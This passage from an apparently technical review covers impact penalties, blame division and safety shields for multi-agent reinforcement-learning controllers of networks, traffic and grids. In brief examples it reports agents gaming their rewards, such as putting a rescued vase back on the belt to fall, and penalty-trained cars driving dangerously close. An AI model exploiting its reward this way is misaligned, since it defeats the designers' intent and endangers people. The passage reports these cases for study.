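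The three variants can lead to different choices. In one grid world, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for others, who enter from different places. In the expected-value version, the agent puts the doll near most of them. In the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for whoever is farthest away. When only losses count, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

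A high coefficient for one neighbour can hurt another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden. The agent walks around the garden when the coefficient for its owner is 1, but when the coefficient is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, and the fence also forces a third agent to take the longer path.

Controllers of infrastructure run continuously and have no last step, so the version for agents that act at the same time fits them better:

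reward = α₁ × own reward + sum over the others of αᵢ × expected reward of agent i

This is the weighted sum from the previous section, except that the agent may be uncertain about what the others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it in a grid world where two agents each had to build a box and needed the same key to enter the factory. Only the first agent learned, as the second followed a script. Agents lost one point per step, and α₁ was 1.

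| Coefficient for the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest coefficients, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second never finishes. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second is 90 points better off, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make it do so. Above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second without raising their total.

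Avoiding harm looks easy in the experiment because the harm is 90 times as large as the sacrifice needed to avoid it. In the two-transmitter example, by contrast, A's weight on B's loss had to exceed 0.69. The result also depends on the second agent's policy being fixed. If both transmitters learned with high coefficients, they could fall into the same on-off cycle as with a shared reward.

The method also needs a realistic set of value functions or rewards for the neighbours. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting these through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try this. They also note that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales. For example, a traffic signal's seconds of delay and a bus company's missed connections have no common unit unless somebody chooses one.

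### Dividing the blame for joint harm

Some actions are harmful only in combination. Suppose two traffic signals each release three cars onto a road with space for five. If either signal had released none, the other's three cars would have fitted. If penalties are based on a comparison with doing nothing, each signal is therefore penalised for the whole blockage, and the penalties add up to twice the actual harm. Under the same rule, none of the 60 data centres from the previous section is penalised for exceeding the grid's limit, because the others would still have exceeded it if one had done nothing.

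*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides one joint penalty among all the agents. Its main example is a warehouse where robots carry shelves. One robot with a large shelf causes no trouble in a narrow corridor, but several at once block it for human workers. The method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
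2. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the side effects of all the plans together.
3. The monitor divides this penalty among the robots.
4. The robots plan again. Their tasks still come first, but each robot avoids its share of the penalty as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of task performance.

To divide the penalty, the monitor considers what would have happened if one robot had carried something else and everything else had stayed the same. Apart from a tiny constant, the formulas are

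bᵢ = ½ × (highest possible penalty + current penalty − lowest penalty robot i could have achieved)

blame for robot i = current penalty × bᵢ ÷ (sum of b over all robots)

For example, suppose the penalty is 6 and the highest possible penalty is 10. Robot 1 could have reduced it to 2 with a smaller shelf. Robot 2 already has a small shelf, and its only alternative would have raised the penalty to 8. Their b-values are 7 and 4, so their shares of the penalty are 3.8 and 2.2. Robot 2 is therefore blamed for more than a third of the penalty, although it could not have reduced it.

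This happens because the formula includes the highest possible penalty, which keeps the values from becoming negative. The same term does ensure that someone is penalised for joint harm. If the 60 data centres face a fixed penalty for exceeding the grid's limit, each gets a sixtieth of it. But a site that stayed connected while the other 59 disconnected would also get a sixtieth, so the formula alone gives it no credit for staying.

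Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of underwater robots, a kitchen and a warehouse, with up to 100 robots. The robots planned with a known model instead of learning by trial and error. The method reduced side effects more than the alternatives in all three settings, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. The best version also trains a model to predict the blame in situations that the original plans did not produce, because robots that avoid the old side effects may otherwise cause new ones.

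The researchers also ran a test with two real robots on an indoor course where some side effects were unavoidable:

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Difference reward, adapted | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, adapted | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment with predictions | 10.3% |

The gap between the last method and the others is much larger than the variation between runs, which was 4 to 7 percentage points. But the experiment used one course with two robots, and the researchers themselves had adapted the two competing methods to the task.

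The method also assumes that each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions, and that the robots affect one another only through the joint penalty. The two-transmitter example doesn't meet this condition, because each link's data rate depends on the other transmitter's power. The monitor must also be given in advance a description of which joint outcomes are harmful and how bad they are, so the method can divide the blame for known side effects but can't discover new ones.

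### When doing nothing is not safe

Choosing a baseline is difficult even for a single agent. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. In the 2018 version of the sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline also took the dish off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Agents meant to save a vase from falling off a belt picked it up, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to fall.

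The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both problems in the 2018 study's tests, but Krakovna and colleagues found a new one in 2020. Suppose an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty, so it leaves the door open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the baseline of never having acted. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, because a good one would let the agent close the door but not put a rescued vase back on the belt.

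When a controller must act continuously, doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Traffic signals have the same problem. In the earlier example with two junctions, suppose West's main street already has a green light, so doing nothing sends more cars into the full road to East. After 20 seconds, that road will contain 30 cars if West does nothing and 25 if it switches to the cross street. With the number of cars on the road as the auxiliary measure, West receives no penalty for blocking the junction but a penalty of 5 for preventing the blockage.

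Engineers can choose a different baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action, which can be fixed in advance or come from an existing policy. For a traffic signal, the reference could be the timing plan that the learned controller replaces. The penalty would then cover only harm beyond what the old plan already caused, much like the rule that a new network congestion controller should do no more harm than the old one.

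The comparison with inaction becomes unreliable when neighbours adapt. Suppose B has moved to another frequency because A was always transmitting. B would return if A left the frequency free for long enough, but not after a single step of silence. At each step, transmitting therefore does B no more harm than staying silent, so the penalty is zero even though B's loss continues. A baseline in which A had never transmitted would include that loss, but someone would then have to predict what B would have done in all that time.

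Penalties are also hard to set in systems where small differences grow quickly. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in such a system leads to a very different future from doing nothing. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one no longer prevents real damage. This could happen on a busy road network, where one extra car can block a junction and change the queues on many other streets.

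### No tests on realistic infrastructure

We found no test of these penalties on a realistic simulator of a cellular network, power grid or road network, and none of the studies in this section used a cloud simulator. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in their survey that research on side effects relied on toy problems and that relative reachability was hard to apply beyond grid worlds. This is partly because the exact method compares every pair of states, which takes a lot of calculation. The five junctions in the previous section have 100,000 combinations of conditions, so the method would have to compare ten billion pairs.

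Attainable utility preservation would be easier to try because it needs only one set of Q-values per auxiliary reward. The traffic simulations described earlier already record queues at every junction. Researchers could train one group of signals with random auxiliary rewards and another with queues at neighbouring junctions as auxiliary rewards. They could then compare delays at junctions that neither set of rewards covers.

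## How much of the surrounding system should a safety shield cover?

An impact penalty works only if it outweighs the reward for the harmful action, whereas a shield blocks the action however large the reward is. But a shield blocks only actions that could break its stated rule, so it protects neighbouring parts of the system only as far as the rule and the model behind it cover them.

### How engineers build a shield

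Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe how to build shields for learned controllers. In their example, a controller learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank efficiently by opening and closing an inlet valve. The construction has four parts:

- The rule. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "next". The tank must always contain more than 0 and less than 100 litres, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for three seconds.
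- The model, a simplified, finite description of everything the surroundings might do. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and users draw up to 1 litre a second.
- The safety game. A program treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The program finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever.
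- The allowed actions. In each state, the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system in the winning region.

The game lets the shield account for the later effects of an action. Opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres could flow in while nobody draws any. The shield therefore allows the valve to be opened only at 93 litres or less, and closed only at 4 litres or more.

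A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) calls the first method pre-shielding and the second post-shielding. Post-shielding also works with a controller that no longer learns, because the controller needs no information about the shield.

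Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to the rule being broken. A correct shield must therefore permit every harm that its rule doesn't cover. If link A's only rule is that its power must never exceed 1, the shield lets A transmit all the time, and B keeps losing 2.044.

### Ericsson's antenna-tilt shields

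In the early 2020s, Ericsson researchers built two kinds of shield for learned controllers of antenna tilt. They tested both on a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 phones, where a controller set the tilt of each cell separately.

The first kind of shield, from *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020), defined safety by performance instead of a logical rule. An action was safe if it did at least as well as a baseline with acceptable performance, such as the rule-based program already in use. In one version, a neural network predicted how each proposed tilt would change the cell's coverage, capacity and quality, and the shield chose the best proposal. In another, the shield mostly followed the baseline at first and gradually handed over to the learned controller.

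Without a shield, the learned controller did much worse than the baseline early in training, but with either version of the shield it stayed close to the baseline from the start. This test resembles the criterion that a new congestion controller should do no more harm than the old one, except that the shield compares results only for the cell itself, not for its neighbours.

The second kind used temporal logic. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, list three example rules. The formulas they print do not quite match their descriptions:

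| Rule in words | What the printed formula requires |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-interference ratio, coverage and quality never get worse together | All three are good at every moment |
| The antenna never overshoots, and eventually reaches high coverage and quality | Each of the three conditions holds at least once |
| High coverage and quality "over all futures" | Coverage is high again and again, and quality at least once |

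An antenna overshoots when its signal reaches too far into neighbouring cells, so the second rule comes closest to protecting them. But as printed, the rule would allow an antenna to overshoot almost all the time.

The quality measure contains some information about neighbouring cells because it depends on differences in signal strength between a cell and its neighbours. Aumayr and colleagues describe it as the effect of interference on those neighbours, while Nikou and colleagues describe it as the effect of interference from them. Neither shield includes a neighbour's coverage or congestion, so pushing phones into a crowded neighbouring cell does not count against an action.

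Under the first rule, the shield raised the share of safe states from 76 to 81.6 per cent and the total reward by 68.5 per cent. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou and Orlić, 2021), a shorter account of the same system, reports that unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. Many remained because the shield could not strictly guarantee safety. It relied on a model estimated from training data, and blocked an action only if the estimated probability of a violation reached 10 per cent.

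Nikou and colleagues kept the model small by including only the measurements that the rule mentions. A model for a rule about coverage and quality therefore leaves out the tilt of a neighbouring antenna. If that tilt changes, the cell's quality may change for a reason the shield cannot predict. They left measuring how much this reduces accuracy to later work.

### Four possible boundaries

A shield can cover the controller's own measurements, a ring of neighbours, a shared resource or the whole system. The table compares what each option requires. The figures for cells count only combinations of 16 possible tilts.

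| Boundary | Data from others | Size of the model | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own measurements | None | 16 for one cell | None |
| Ring of neighbours | Their current settings and measurements | 268 million for a cell and six neighbours | Neighbours report honestly |
| Shared resource | How much is free, and every request for it | 52 levels of use for a pool of 51 resource blocks | All users obey one arbiter |
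| Whole system | Everything | About 2 × 10²⁵ for 21 cells | All owners give up the final decision |

When the harm passes through a single bottleneck, a boundary around the shared resource often gives the most protection for the effort. AURA, the arbiter on the 5G testbed, had a boundary of this kind. The traffic example is similar. A shield that measures only West's queues would allow the 20 seconds of green that block the junction. If it also measures the free space on the road to East, it can stop West from ever releasing more cars than will fit.

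Interference has no such bottleneck, so a shield against it needs data from a ring of cells. The ring can change. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), each shield covers one region, and an agent stays where it is unless the shields on both sides of a border allow it to cross. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* lets shields merge and split as the situation changes.

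Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that regional shields save little computation if many agents interact, and that the merging shields cannot guarantee safety indefinitely because they look only a limited number of steps ahead. Both designs are for agents that move around. Traffic signals stay in place, but the area their shield should cover can still change, since a queue that spreads through two junctions affects drivers well beyond the neighbouring junctions.

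### Two links that must never transmit together

A central shield can check the choices of several controllers together, but this requires constant communication. Alternatively, each controller can have its own list of allowed actions. Every combination of allowed actions then has to be safe, because nothing checks the combination before it happens.

Suppose the rule forbids the two transmitters from transmitting at the same time. A central shield would allow three of the four combinations. The table shows what happens when each link has its own shield.

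| What each link may do | Highest total rate | Is the rule safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that is safe for at least one choice by the other | 3.459 (2.83 if both transmit) | No, both may transmit |
| Only what is safe for every choice by the other | 0 | Yes |
| B promises to stay silent, so A may transmit | 3.459 | Yes |
| A transmits only in odd steps and B only in even steps | 3.459 | Yes |

In the second row, A may not transmit because B might, and B may not transmit because A might, so both stay silent even though either could safely use the frequency alone. The last two rows are contracts, in which local promises together guarantee the rule. Both contracts give the same total, but only turn-taking gives both links some bandwidth.

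The strict approach in the second row can even leave a site with no safe action. In the earlier example of 60 data centres with 25 megawatts each, the grid could safely lose 1,000 megawatts. If a site has to assume that all the others may disconnect, it cannot keep the loss within that limit, because the other 59 would exceed it by themselves. But if 20 sites promise to stay connected, the other 40 can disconnect whenever they need to.

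### Independent permissions

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) divides a central shield into local ones. For each state, the algorithm picks one safe combination of actions, then tries adding other actions one at a time. It keeps an action only if every new combination that action creates is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

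If the algorithm starts with both transmitters silent, it can allow A to transmit, but it must then forbid B from transmitting because both might transmit together. Melcer and colleagues call this giving one agent the "right of way". The total is 3.459 rather than 0, but the algorithm chooses which agent gets priority arbitrarily, without considering which choice would bring more reward.

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids where two learned agents had to swap places without colliding. Each agent had five possible actions, giving 25 combinations. The central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of them and the local shields 22.07, so dividing the shield restricted the agents only slightly more. No collisions occurred with either kind of shield, while agents without one had an average of 12.3 collisions in 100 test runs on one map.

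The agents usually scored about as well with local shields as with a central one, but on one map with random starting positions they scored 80.3 with local shields and 88.4 with the central one. The method also saves no computation at the design stage, because designers have to build the central shield first. Even for two agents on a grid, that shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable ones.

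### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues arrange the agents in an order instead of building a central shield. Each agent may rely only on guarantees from those before it. This prevents circular arguments, in which two guarantees depend on each other and neither is established independently.

Their main example is a simulated line of cars in which each controlled car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. No car in the middle can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might crash into it and bring it to a halt. The researchers therefore start the order at the back. The last car relies on no other car, and each of the others may assume that the car behind will not hit it.

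Separate local shields were much faster to compute than a central one. With three cars and the full range of distances, the program computing the central shield had finished less than 3 per cent of its work after 12 hours. When the researchers reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

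A second simulation is closer to infrastructure. Ten chemical plants supply one another and must not overflow, and the two that supply customers must not run empty. One of these two could face more demand than its outside supplier can meet, so it can be guaranteed not to run empty only if the plants upstream do not run empty either. The first three plants in the order have enough outside supply and do not rely on any other plant. The program built all the shields in less than a second.

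The researchers wrote the promises by hand and describe finding good ones as an art. The method also needs an agent that can keep its promise without relying on another agent's. Four junctions around a city block may not include one, because when every road around the block is busy, each junction can keep its own road clear only if the next one does, and the last depends on the first.

### Jointly certified contracts

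The three-stage method in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circular promises by checking them all together.

First, a program searches for possible contracts by listing short temporal-logic promises for each agent and combining them, up to a set number of combinations. It rejects any combination that does not logically imply the global rule. For the two transmitters, "B is always silent" is enough, but "A's power never exceeds 1" is not.

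Next, the program checks each remaining contract. It starts with all possible states of the system and removes those where a promise is broken. It then repeatedly removes any state where no set of local permissions is certain to keep the system among the remaining states. When there are no more states to remove, it certifies the contract if the starting state is still there. The circular promises are then sound, because they all hold at the start and every permitted combination of actions keeps them true for another step.

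Finally, the system selects a contract while the agents learn. It trains them under one contract for a block of five or ten runs, records the team's reward and then chooses the contract with the highest score:

score = recent average reward + β × √(log(1 + N) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of blocks under that contract, with older blocks counting for less, N is the total for all contracts (with a minimum of 1), and β sets how much the system experiments. For example, suppose β is 1, N is 11, and one contract has an average reward of 3.0 after ten blocks while another has 2.9 after one. Their scores are about 3.5 and 4.5, so the system tries the second contract again. Experimenting does not risk breaking the rule, because the system chooses only among contracts that are already certified and switches only between runs.

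The researchers tested the method with learned agents in six small simulations:

| Simulation | Global rule | Contracts checked | Contracts certified | Do ordinary separate shields exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | Gaps stay within safe limits | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Trains on a single track | No deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Collecting food together | No failed attempt to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
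| Routes on a grid | Reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Warehouse robots | Nobody blocks a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Doors and pressure plates | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | No |

In the last simulation, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Without promises from the other two, the runner's shield has to allow for them walking away. The researchers used a cautious substitute that kept the runner out of the doorways, so it could never reach the goal. When the others promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

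Where ordinary separate shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and approached the reward of a centrally controlled team. Training with one common learning method took 0.73 to 1.04 hours, about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library of contracts.

The results are encouraging, but the simulations had only two or three controlled agents, and none modelled a real infrastructure network. The researchers also did not test contracts against the algorithm by Melcer and colleagues, which always finds at least one safe combination if a central shield exists. The experiments therefore show that contracts beat the strictest kind of separate shield, but not that they beat every way of dividing a shield.

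*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to divide up tasks rather than to shield against unsafe actions. Each contract sets a time limit and a required probability of success. Any agent that can meet these terms may take over the contract without the other agents having to change. In three simulations, teams using these contracts completed every final test, while comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time.

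Being able to replace one agent without changing the rest would be useful in networks with software from several vendors. But the method assumes that agents outside a task can stay idle without affecting it. A transmitter can do this by staying silent, but a traffic signal affects traffic in every state.

### When the guarantee fails

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes everything that can happen. If the water tank's inlet could deliver 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Even for simple grids, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

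The model also has to be finite. If a cell has three measurements with ten levels each, it has 1,000 possible states, and a ring of seven cells has 10²¹. Using fewer levels makes the model smaller, but the shield must then account for every value within a level and may block more actions than necessary.

Local shields also depend on what each agent can observe. The same three researchers note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024) that earlier shields for several agents required all of them to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they try to learn both the model and the rule, but still assume that every agent can observe the whole environment.

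Contracts add another risk, because they let a controller take actions that are safe only if others keep their promises. PJM's proposed ride-through rule is in effect such a promise from data-centre owners to everyone else on the grid. If each of the 20 sites in the earlier example kept its promise in 99 per cent of disturbances, independently of the others, all 20 would stay connected in only 82 per cent of disturbances. Asking a few more sites to promise would add a safety margin, but sites with identical equipment might all fail together.

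Slow harm is difficult to shield against because each step may be harmless on its own. A rule can limit the total, but the shield must then store past choices. To allow link A to transmit in at most 10 of any 20 consecutive steps, the shield must track the last 19 choices, which can form up to 524,288 patterns. Counting within fixed blocks of 20 steps needs only about 200 states, but A could then transmit for 20 steps in a row by using the last 10 steps of one block and the first 10 of the next.

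Sometimes every action hurts someone. Suppose the rule forbids the two links from transmitting together, but also requires each to have a data rate of at least 1 in every step. No action satisfies both conditions, so no shield exists. When a network could not satisfy a rule, Nikou and colleagues changed the rule by trial and error. Here, the rule could instead require an average of 1 over every two steps, because each link averages 1.73 when they take turns. Choosing which condition to relax means deciding who bears the loss, and solving the safety game does not settle that choice.

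### Hard limits or prices?

A hard limit can reduce performance if it forbids something that is only sometimes harmful. At a cross-gain of 0.1, the two links reach a total of 5.17 when both transmit. A shield that still forbids this would reduce the total to 3.459, a loss of about a third. A penalty for harm would let both transmit.

But a penalty lets a controller accept a small risk of disaster in return for a steady gain. Brorholt and colleagues also trained cars without a shield, with a penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state. Many of these cars still crashed. The best-performing group had a lower cost than the cars with shields (16,854 compared with 26,435), but it achieved this by driving very close together and risking a crash. The two groups also used different learning methods, so the shield may not explain the whole difference in cost.

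Hard limits therefore suit harm that is sudden, severe or difficult to reverse, provided that engineers can state and measure the threshold. Prices suit gradual harm, where the right amount depends on how much everyone gains or loses. Many systems need both:

| Harm | Better remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cars entering a full road | Hard limit | A few extra cars can block a whole junction, and sensors can measure the free space |
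| Data centres disconnecting together | Hard limit | A price is too slow, and each site's separate effect may appear to be zero |
| Radio interference | Price | The best arrangement depends on the strength of the coupling |
| A noisy neighbour slowing a disk | Price, plus a limit for severe cases | Some slowdown is acceptable, but a service may fail beyond a certain point |
| Waiting at a traffic signal | Weights for each group, plus a maximum wait | Every green light delays somebody |
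| Batteries charging on one street | Price, plus a limit at the transformer's capacity | Cheap power is useful until the transformer overloads |

A price can also help determine who has to satisfy a hard limit. If 20 of the 60 data centres must promise to stay connected, the grid operator could pay the sites that can do so most cheaply, provided any 20 would serve the grid equally well.
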